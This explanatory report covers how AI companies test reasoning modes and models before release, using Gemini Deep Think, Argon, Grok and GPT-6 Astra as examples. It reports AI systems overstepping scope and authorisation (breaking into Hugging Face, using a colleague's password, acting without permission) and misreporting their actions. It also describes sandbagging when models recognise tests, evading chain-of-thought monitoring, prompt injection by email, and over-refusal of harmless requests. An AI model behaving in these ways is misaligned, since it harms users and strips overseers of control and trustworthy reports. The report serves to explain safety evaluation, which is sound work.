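# Safety review before the release of a frontier AI reasoning mode: what it covers, why one tier is held back, and how long it takes

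## What a reasoning mode is and what a pre-release review checks

On 18 November 2025 Google released its large language model Gemini 3 Pro to everyone and announced Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting in which Gemini spends much more computation on each answer. Only safety testers got Deep Think at first. Subscribers to Google's top plan would have to wait because the company was "taking extra time for safety evaluations", according to chief executive Sundar Pichai's launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. This report examines why a setting would need its own tests, what those tests consist of, how long they take, and how someone outside Google could tell whether the company did them well.

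A pre-release review is the set of tests, safeguard checks and decisions that a company completes before people outside it get general access to a model or a product tier. A tier is a version with its own capability, price or access rules. Deep Think, for example, came with the Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month when Willison (2025) described the earlier edition in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Google built that edition on Gemini 2.5 and released it on 1 August 2025. Many of the examples below come from that edition because Google published an account of how it worked and how it was tested.

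### How a reasoning mode works

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of one) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. A developer can get more computation from the same model by having it write more before it answers or by running it more than once. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, in which they can split a problem into steps, try an approach and abandon it. A reasoning mode raises the thinking budget, which is the computation, tokens or time the model may use on one answer. The mode runs on a trained model called the base model, whose weights are the numbers set by training.

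Deep Think also generates many ideas at once and revises or combines them before it answers, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics problem for which the model might attempt a proof by contradiction while also testing solutions based on Rolle's theorem and on Newton's inequalities.

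Making more attempts at a problem raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts. With *p* at 5% and *n* at 32, it is about 81%. In practice, the attempts come from the same model and share its blind spots, so the chance is lower. A correct attempt is also useful only if the system can pick it out from the wrong ones.

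There are several ways to pick an answer. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* names some research methods that came before Deep Think. In Self-Consistency, the system samples many chains of thought and takes the answer that most of them reach. In Tree-of-Thought, it scores partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the others. Neither Google's announcement nor its model card for the 2.5 edition describes how Deep Think chooses. Tools make the choice easier. Deep Think can execute code and search the web, so it can run a candidate program to see whether it works.

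A reasoning mode may use the base model's weights, or the company may have trained them further. A switch in a menu is weak evidence that only the thinking budget has changed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving, along with access to a collection of high-quality mathematical solutions, yet users turned the mode on with a switch in the app while they had Gemini 2.5 Pro selected. For the next edition, Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, told subscribers to choose Gemini 3 Pro and then press "Deep Think". She credited parallel reasoning for the gains and did not mention training.

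One comparison suggests that the 2.5 edition of Deep Think did more than repeated sampling. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% with the best of 32 attempts, and Deep Think scored 60.7% with a single run. That run included parallel chains of its own, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from training and how much from better selection. The thinking budget clearly mattered too. A variant of the same model had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by reasoning for hours, while the faster version released to subscribers reached bronze.

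### Why more computation can change the risk

Someone locked out of their own house might ask an AI system how to open the front door without a key. A quick answer lists the usual tricks, most of which will fail on that door. With a large thinking budget, the system can work out which lock the door probably has, consider five approaches, discard those that wouldn't work on a deadbolt, and return an ordered procedure with a fallback at each step. That answer is much more useful, both to the owner and to a burglar who types the same words.

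Dangerous projects also tend to be long, and small error rates compound over many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it gets the whole task right about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%. A reasoning mode that helps the model catch its own mistakes could move it from the lower figure towards the higher one without giving it any new knowledge.

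The numbers are invented, but the gap they describe is real. Google reports that outside specialists who regularly tested its models for weapons risks had concluded that the models could synthesise information but did not provide enough of the consistent, verified detail that a working protocol needs. Longer and better-checked reasoning directly addresses that weakness, but it does not supply laboratory skill or restricted materials, which Google also lists among the obstacles to an attack. In Google's automated tests, 2.5 Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on content safety overall, though it also refused more harmless requests. Because a mode can be safer in everyday use and still be more dangerous when used by a determined expert, a review has to check both.

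### Frameworks, thresholds and risk areas

A company sets out the rules for such a review in its safety framework, its published commitments that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Google issued its first framework in May 2024. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI commentator thezvi names Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the equivalents.

A framework centres on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls these Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Because a model can improve between tests, Google also sets a somewhat lower early warning threshold, which it calls an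 "alert threshold". When a model crosses it, Google must look more closely and prepare a response, even though the model may not have reached the capability threshold. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

None of these lines is exact. Google writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Four risk areas recur:

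- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or CBRN for short. Testers look for uplift: how much further a person with modest resources could get with the model than without generative AI.
- Cyberattack. A model might break into systems by itself, or might cut the cost and skill that human attackers need.
- Automated AI research. If models take over the work of improving models, capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to manage them. Google's highest threshold here is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.
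- Loss of control. A model might act against its operators' intentions and hide it. Tests measure situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight.

The list of risk areas varies by year and by company. When Google tested 2.5 Deep Think, its fourth area was "deceptive alignment". By its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google had added harmful manipulation, meaning changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and treated misalignment as exploratory. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists five tests of AI research ability for OpenAI and "None" for some of its competitors. If a developer reports nothing about a risk area, it may therefore not have tested for it.

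### The parts of a review, in order

The company first decides which tests each version needs. Under the 2026 framework, Google runs a full capability assessment before a new frontier model first goes to anyone outside the company, and a lighter check on later versions to see whether they need a full assessment too. It treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one foundational training run. A reasoning mode can therefore count as a version of a model that Google has already assessed, and Google then has to judge whether the earlier results still hold. For 2.5 Deep Think, it decided that they did not and ran the full set of tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that for Flash, a weaker relative of Gemini 3 Pro, the company relied on Pro's results. Google has to make this judgment again with every update. In February 2026, it released a major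 upgrade to Deep Think under the same name, and the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, rose from the 45.1% that Doshi had reported to the 84.6% in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

Capability tests then measure what the system can do at its best. Testers usually switch off the safeguards for this, to learn how dangerous the system would be if they failed. Drawing out the system's best performance is called elicitation. It matters a great deal for a reasoning mode because a test with a small thinking budget may miss the ability that sets the mode apart.

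Behaviour tests measure what the system tends to do when people use it, including whether it complies with harmful requests, misleads its users, or refuses innocent questions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers "abuse potential" and "concerning propensities" separately from dual-use capabilities. xAI ran all the tests on a near-final checkpoint, a version of the model saved shortly before release, so the results apply to the product only to the extent that the two are alike.

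The review next checks the safeguards, the measures that lower risk in use: training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, and limits on access. Red teams, which are people or programs that try to make a system fail or cause harm, attack these safeguards. One of their standard tools is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

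People outside the company may join at this point or much earlier. A trusted tester is a selected user who gets the product before general release. An external evaluator is an organisation that tests the model or examines the company's evidence. According to Pichai's announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute got early access to Gemini 3, and firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it independently.

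The release decision depends on all of this. If a model has reached a capability threshold, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to reviewing safety cases before external launches. The company prepared one for 2.5 Deep Think even though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold. An internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the safety case and made the release decision.

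A company can approve a release without giving everyone access. In a staged release, it opens access in steps, to different groups or at different levels of capability. Google's framework treats small private deployments as less risky than public ones, and allows a small group of trusted testers access before a full capability assessment if the responsible body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

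After release, the company monitors how people use the mode. For 2.5 Deep Think, an automated process flagged suspicious use, human reviewers, including weapons specialists, read what it flagged, and Google could disable accounts. The company may revisit its safeguards or safety case based on what the reviewers learn.

The order is tidier on paper than in practice. Google launched 2.5 Deep Think while outside testing for deceptive behaviour was still under way.

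Outsiders learn about most of this from the model card (some companies call it a system card), which is the developer's published account of a model's tests and limits. The card for 2.5 Deep Think was 20 pages long. For Gemini 4 Argon, a whole model rather than a mode, thezvi counted 14 pages of model card and 217 pages of separate safety report. According to its contents list, that report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers whether a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, a topic absent from the Deep Think card.

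### Staged release from 2019 to 2026

Companies released models in stages long before reasoning modes existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared misuse. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. In August 2025, Google divided access to 2.5 Deep Think by thinking budget: Ultra subscribers got the faster version, and a small group of mathematicians and academics got the one that reasons for hours. The prominent cases of 2026 involve whole models rather than modes. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports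 that Google plans to give access to paying developers and Ultra subscribers next, followed by a wider rollout.

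## Deciding what to test and measuring the mode at full thinking time

A safety review starts with the choice of whether to test the new mode separately or rely on the base model's tests. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think its own full review and published a separate model card for it on 1 August 2025. A preview version of the base model already had a card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated twelve weeks earlier. Other companies have referred readers to the base model's tests for similar modes.

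### A separate review or the base model's

OpenAI took the other course with o3-pro, a slower and more thorough setting of its reasoning model o3. Johnivan (2025), in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'*, reported the launch in June 2025. The safety details were in the system card for the o3 family, according to *OpenAI launches o3-pro model for high-stakes tasks*. In that card, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group placed o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, below the "High" threshold in all three areas the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Readers had to assume that this finding also held for o3-pro.

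By April 2026 OpenAI had a more explicit policy. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model run with parallel computation, and that OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change a risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi considers this fine in most cases. But OpenAI has to decide where to look before it has Pro's results, so it is most likely to miss a change where nobody expected one.

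xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode, in which several subagents work on a request. xAI ran some behaviour tests in both, and the results sometimes differed. On very hard questions, for example, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 19% for the single agent and 26% for the group. But xAI reports its weapons, cyber and manipulation tests for the single agent only.

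There is a good argument for relying on the base model's review. A mode that uses the same weights has the same knowledge. Customers can already use the API to ask the base model one question a hundred times and keep the best answer, and some will build better software around the model than the company did. If the original review allowed for this, as it should have, a mode that merely repeats and selects adds little, and a second full review would take up specialists' time and produce little new information.

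The argument then depends on how thoroughly the company tested the base model. If testers gave it one quick attempt at each question, they learned little about what a hundred attempts would produce. The argument also fails when the company has trained the mode further, as Google did with Deep Think. And customers can't copy everything a mode does. If the company hides the model's chain of thought, only the company's own system can combine half-finished ideas from many chains.

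Deep Think is the best evidence for reviewing a reasoning mode separately from its base model. Google ran the full set of tests because of what it called "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had evaluated before, and the tests produced an early warning on weapons knowledge. The model card says a cyber warning carried over from 2.5 Pro but presents the weapons warning as new. If Google had relied on the base model's results, it might have released the mode without the extra safeguards.

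Under its 2026 framework, Google requires a new full assessment of a later version only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and that increase could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide, staff look at the version's origins, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

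Google makes this check when a round of post-training ends. A mode that only raises the thinking budget involves no new training, so nothing in the written procedure clearly triggers the check. The framework covers such modes elsewhere, in its rules for testing models. Google tries to test each model with the amount of computation and the supporting software that later systems built on it will probably have. Under these rules, a mode can safely inherit the base model's review if the original testers anticipated the mode's budget.

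### What extra thinking does to a test score

To isolate the effect of thinking time, a tester would run the same dangerous-capability tests on one model at several thinking budgets and plot the scores. Google instead compares Deep Think with earlier models. Because Deep Think also had extra training, the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking time, but it does show where the mode scored higher.

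| Test | Deep Think's result | Compared with earlier Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, multiple choice | Reported as average scores over 100 runs | Higher than the next best model on every benchmark |
| Biological, radiological and nuclear topics, open questions | Graded by specialists | Often more detailed, sometimes more accurate |
| Key cyber skills, 48 challenges | 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | Better than 2.5 Pro |
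| Autonomous hacking, 102 challenges | 73 of 76 easy, 13 of 13 medium, 3 of 13 hard | Better, but not substantially |
| AI research engineering, 5 tasks | 0.96 on a scale set by human-written solutions | About the same as 2.5 Pro |
| Situational awareness, 11 challenges | 3 solved | On par |

Deep Think scored much higher than 2.5 Pro on ordinary benchmarks. It got 87.6% against 74.2% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and 34.8% against 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. But the two models scored about the same on the AI research tasks, which also involve a lot of coding. General benchmarks are therefore a rough guide to dangerous capabilities, though Google now uses them to help decide whether a new version needs a full assessment.

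The key-skills result is the closest thing in the card to evidence about thinking budgets. Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The 2.5 Pro models had 50 attempts at each challenge. Deep Think had 50 at the hard ones and between 32 and 46 at the rest, yet it did better. However, each Deep Think attempt contained several lines of thought and so used more computation than one attempt by the base model, which means that even an equal number of attempts did not give them equal budgets. Google gave some older models only 10 to 30 attempts, which makes the progress since then look larger than it was.

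The number of attempts matters because an attacker may need only one success, and a hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and keep trying until one does. If a model solves a challenge on 2% of independent attempts, testers have about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 98% chance in 200.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from failure. If a model fails a challenge ten times out of ten, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%. After fifty straight failures, that figure falls to about 6%. Google gave Deep Think ten attempts at each hard challenge in the autonomous suite, and the model left ten of the thirteen unsolved. Those failures are good evidence that the model was unreliable at such work, but much weaker evidence that an attacker who kept trying would have failed.

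More attempts don't help if each one is too short. If a task takes 200,000 tokens, a model that has to stop at 64,000 will fail every time until testers raise the limit. Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million for Gemini 4 Argon, which is a whole model rather than a mode, The Indian Express reports. Tests run at the old limit could have missed any ability that needs more tokens. Because a low limit can hide a capability completely, testers can't estimate what a model can do at a higher limit by adding a safety margin to its low-limit score.

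### One assessment, step by step

Google's cyber assessment of 2.5 Deep Think is a good example of how these choices work together, because the company published the number of tasks and attempts.

Google began with a threat model, an account of who might use the system to cause harm, how, and where they would get stuck without it. It used intelligence about real attacks and advice from specialists to pick a representative set of cyberattacks. From these it identified four skills an attacker needs: researching the target, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. A model would reach the capability threshold for cyber uplift if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

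To test for those skills, Google matched 48 challenges from an outside vendor to the four areas. A second suite tested autonomous hacking with 102 challenges in which the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Google points out that this suite can't rule out uplift, because a human hacker might get help with parts of an attack that it doesn't cover. Google had also made a few of the key-skills challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, since testing 2.5 Pro, so comparing the new scores with those in the earlier report will underestimate the progress.

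To elicit a model's abilities, testers give it tools, good instructions and software that lets it act over many steps. They may also use a "helpful-only" variant, a version of the model without its usual training to refuse. The Future of Life Institute lists such variants, along with extended thinking, among the test conditions that Anthropic discloses. Google explains in its 2026 framework that this work is needed because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try much harder than it does.

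Elicitation can also fail because a broken test environment lowers the score. For Deep Think, Google read a sample of transcripts to look for false failures and bugs, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to speed up the sorting. It also looked for cheating, which can raise a score above the model's real ability, and found no evidence of invalid experiments. Some of the best results came from unusual but legitimate solutions.

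The thinking budget is the least satisfactory part of Google's account. Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think. The released version had a slightly different thinking prompt and changes that helped it handle longer outputs. Google doesn't believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, and it may well be right. But if the tested version was worse at long outputs, its scores were probably too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. For the cyber tests, Google gives the number of attempts but not the thinking budget for each. The problem is larger for the mathematicians' version, which reasons for hours, because tests of a faster version can't establish what it can do.

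Scores mean little without a human comparison. Google rated the difficulty of its cyber challenges by whether a college student, a graduate student or an experienced professional could be expected to solve them. Specialists studied the results and individual transcripts before deciding whether the model had reached the threshold.

Other companies compare the model's scores with people's. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, xAI reports 54% for Grok 4.20 and 22% for its human baseline. It warns that such baselines probably underestimate specialists working on the problem they know best. xAI also writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than people on CloningScenarios, a test of multi-step genetics problems, which contradicts the scores it prints, 67% for the model and 60% for people.

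Google concluded that Deep Think had not reached either cyber capability threshold because it still struggled with the hardest challenges. It had met the lower alert threshold for cyber uplift, as 2.5 Pro had earlier, and Google was already testing more often as a result.

The safety margin between the alert and the capability threshold has to be wide enough that a model won't cross it before the next assessment. Under the 2026 framework, Google can test more often or move the alert if models are improving too fast for the margin. If a model sets off the alert but staff conclude that it is still far from the capability threshold, they may set the alert at a higher level.

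A margin of this kind suits gradual improvement, but a company can multiply a model's thinking budget in one day by adding a mode, which uses up much of the margin. It is safer to test the base model from the start at the highest budget the company plans to offer.

### The early warning on weapons knowledge

In August 2025 Google defined a model as reaching its first CBRN capability threshold if it could significantly help a person with few resources use dual-use scientific methods, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. Google tested 2.5 Deep Think against this threshold in several ways.

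Google used multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry, shuffling the answers over 100 runs to reduce the effects of chance and answer order. It treats the knowledge in these questions as necessary for an attack but not sufficient, so a low score is reassuring but a high score only means that the company needs to investigate further. Strong models now score so high that the tests provide little of that reassurance. On the biology part of a widely used test of weapons-related knowledge, xAI reports 91% for Grok 4.20 and 61% for people.

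The next questions were open-ended, and each covered one step in a longer process. They ranged from beginner questions to problems that take a doctorate and years of experience. Specialists found some answers more precise and potentially usable, but the model did not consistently help with every step where an attacker would likely get stuck.

Google also had eight internal and seven external specialists go through selected scenarios from beginning to end. It asked them how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold. It released the mode with added safeguards.

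Deep Think had crossed only the lower alert threshold, although The Decoder reported that it had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas". The 15 specialists found that it helped with some steps and left gaps at others, so the warning doesn't show that a beginner could build a weapon with it. Their judgments were also estimates. They didn't agree on how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, and nobody compared people attempting the laboratory work with Deep Think to people attempting it without.

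The warning also can't tell us how much of the danger came from thinking longer. Deep Think had extra training, and Google had improved its tests. The company writes that its changing methods had made it better at spotting uplift, and it carried out the in-depth specialist exercise as an addition for this model. The exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason for the warning. It is possible that 2.5 Pro would have looked more worrying too if the same 15 people had spent as much time with it. (This is a problem with any finding that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, if the tests got better in between.)

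Google ran these tests without the safeguards it later added, so they don't measure how much help an ordinary user could get from the released product.

Anthropic, like Google, has released a system it couldn't clear. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg describe how the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, a whole model rather than a mode, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. They ask whether the tests behind such decisions measure an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon. The tests seem better at showing that a model is far from dangerous than at settling a close case, and a company with a close case has to choose its safeguards before it knows whether the model needs them.

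### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

The October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon uses both kinds of level in Google's 2026 framework: Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for severe harm, and the lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant harm. Argon is a whole model, not a mode, so its results don't isolate what a reasoning mode adds. But they show how much capabilities, and Google's way of describing them, had changed in 14 months.

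thezvi quotes the report's summary, in which Google says that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It names three:

- Cyber Uplift Level 1, a CCL. A model at this level gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- CBRN Uplift Level 1, a CCL, for biological information. A model at this level gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale.
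- Stealth and Situational Awareness, a TCL. A model at this level is good enough at both that, without added measures, Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control.

Google cautiously describes Argon as "approaching" these levels, without claiming that it reached them or that it was safely below them. Google is more definite about AI research. According to the headings in its report, there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of the work, and people remained involved although models were automating some parts of it.

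These findings are not directly comparable with Deep Think's because the levels had changed. The 2025 CBRN threshold covered people with few resources causing mass casualties. The 2026 version covers people with low to medium resources and replaces mass casualties with added expected harm on a severe scale. The more striking change is that the stealth level, which had almost the same definition in the Deep Think card, went from a CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 to a TCL. Under the 2026 framework, a model that reaches a TCL needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. A list of the critical levels Argon might be near would therefore leave out an ability that Google had called critical the year before.

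The report also explains in more detail how the tests worked. It has a general section on elicitation and further ones for cyber and manipulation, while the Deep Think card had a short note. But thezvi still found the table of thresholds confusing and often couldn't tell what a score meant.

### How much machine time the tests need

It's easy to check whether computers could need months to work through the questions in a mode's safety tests.

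Suppose a company asks a reasoning mode 300 questions, ten times each, and each answer takes five minutes. The answers take 250 hours in total, or 12.5 hours if the company runs 20 at once. Tasks in which the model acts as an agent take longer. A hundred such tasks, with five attempts at each and four hours per attempt, take 2,000 hours, or about four days with 20 attempts running at once.

Real reviews can use many more attempts. Based on Google's figures for 2.5 Deep Think, the autonomous hacking suite took 1,150 attempts, the key-skills challenges between about 1,750 and 2,250, and the AI research tasks at least 100, for a total of roughly 3,000 to 3,500. If every attempt took four hours, which is generous for a challenge that a college student could solve, the full set would take about four weeks with 20 running at once, or three days with 200. A company that can serve a mode to paying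 subscribers can probably run 200 at once.

Longer outputs add to the total. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model writes 64,000 tokens in about 11 minutes and a million in nearly three hours, which still fits within the four hours allowed above.

On these assumptions, machine time alone does not explain why a review takes months, though people's time might explain more of it. If specialists read one in twenty of 3,000 runs and spent an hour on each, they would need 150 hours, or nearly a month of one person's work. They also have to write the tasks and fix the faulty ones. If the company then changes the model, they may have to repeat much of the testing.

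### When the model knows it is being tested

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, it will fail their test only 10% of the time, and if it doesn't, it will always fail. The model fails. The testers can now lower their estimate from 20% to about 2%. But suppose that a model with the ability would recognise the test half the time and fail it on purpose whenever it did. The same failure now leaves the estimate at about 12%. The testers have the same transcript and the same score, and know much less than they thought they did. (The numbers are invented.)

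A high score doesn't have this problem, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a difficult server, though it might find a way to cheat.

Companies commonly count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. xAI found this in 9% of its audit scenarios for Grok 4.20, close to the figures for the model's two predecessors. Those scenarios tested behaviour, and the rate could differ in tests of dangerous knowledge. xAI also notes that the figure doesn't rule out awareness that the model doesn't express.

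This makes a falling rate hard to interpret. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* argues that spoken awareness should peak when a model is capable enough to notice a test but not capable enough to avoid saying so. After that point, the rate would fall while the problem got worse.

thezvi reports that awareness of being tested was much higher in Argon than before, and found mixed evidence on how much it affected the results. thezvi also reports that Argon can often get around monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This gives some protection against a model carrying out a difficult attack unnoticed, but none against sandbagging, because a sandbagging model performs badly on purpose.

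Tests of situational awareness have a similar weakness. Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges, some of which required it to notice that it could edit the files limiting its own actions. The low score suggests that it did not understand its circumstances very well, but a model that understood them well enough to deliberately underperform could have scored the same.

A better check is to compare results on dangerous tasks with results on harmless ones that need similar skills. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* suggests looking for the reason when the two don't match. For example, if a model can troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work like a specialist but fails at every closely related task with a dangerous use, the failures should be examined further.

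With a reasoning mode, testers could also raise the thinking budget and see whether both sets of scores rise. If only the harmless scores rose, that would be a warning sign, though it can have an innocent explanation. For example, Deep Think's coding score went up by 13 points while its AI research score stayed about level with 2.5 Pro's. This may be because a long research task depends on things that a programming puzzle doesn't test.

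## Testing the mode's behaviour and its safeguards

Besides measuring what a reasoning mode can do, the company must test before release whether the mode follows its instructions in ordinary use and whether its safeguards stop people from using it to cause harm.

A model can do well on tests of its behaviour and badly on tests of its safeguards, or the reverse. Suppose an accountant asks an AI agent to reconcile a month of invoices. The agent can't open one of the folders, so it finds and uses a colleague's password. A filter for harmful requests wouldn't catch this, because the accountant asked for nothing harmful. If a criminal asks the same agent for software that steals passwords and it writes the software, it has followed its instructions when it should have refused.

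Training a model to follow instructions more closely can make it more useful to criminals unless its training to refuse also improves. Scores for behaviour and for safeguards can move separately. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, a whole model rather than a mode, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was less resistant to jailbreaks.

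Misuse and loss of control also call for different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He says loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

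Some attacks raise both problems at once. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) opens with the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise their latest emails. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions for the agent. If the agent obeys, an outsider has misused it, and it has done something its user never wanted. Researchers call this prompt injection. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports testing for it with AgentDojo, a suite of agent tasks.

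### Scope, authorisation and truthful reporting

Scope is the work the user asked for. Authorisation is permission for steps within that work, such as spending money or logging in to someone's account. If a user tells an agent to tidy up a server, deleting an old database is within scope, but the agent may still need to ask first. Testers also check whether the agent's report of its work is true.

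Easy tasks reveal little about any of this, because a model can finish them without breaking the rules. A better test makes the job very hard or impossible and leaves open a forbidden way to finish it. OpenAI built such a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

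That is a large improvement, but it may be a narrow one. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulation. A model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach without learning the general rule, so a company that designs a test around its last accident will tend to miss other kinds.

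Graders test truthful reporting by comparing what the model claims with a log of what it did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool in its contents. A model fails a test of this kind if it presents an answer as though it had looked it up, instead of reporting that it couldn't. False claims are fairly easy to catch this way, but omissions are harder because the grader has to decide what the user needed to know.

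OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is useful evidence because real tasks should look less like a test to the model than invented ones. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, is lower than Sol's, so some of the drop in flags could come from monitors missing more misbehaviour.

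An agent can pass every test of scope by doing very little. If it asks permission before each step, or gives up at the first error, it never oversteps. Testers therefore also need tasks on which the agent should carry on.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Astra is a whole model rather than a mode. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation or on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

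Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than the model before it, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. "Deceptive" is a strong word for this, because a mismatch between a report and a log proves that the report was wrong, but not that the model meant to mislead anyone. A user who relies on the report may suffer the same damage either way.

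GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. This improvement matters to customers. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist "even when it hits friction".

The trade-off between persistence and staying within scope could arise from training that rewards finished tasks. Users want an agent to try something else when a program crashes, but to stop when it reaches a locked folder they have no right to open. This training teaches a model to get past both kinds of obstacle unless someone also checks how it does so. A model that could reliably tell a fault from a prohibition would improve on both persistence and scope, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but OpenAI hadn't achieved this with GPT-6.1 Astra.

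News outlets disagreed about whether the model's release had been delayed (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*) or cancelled (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). "Cancelled" was closer to the truth, because OpenAI never gave the public that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

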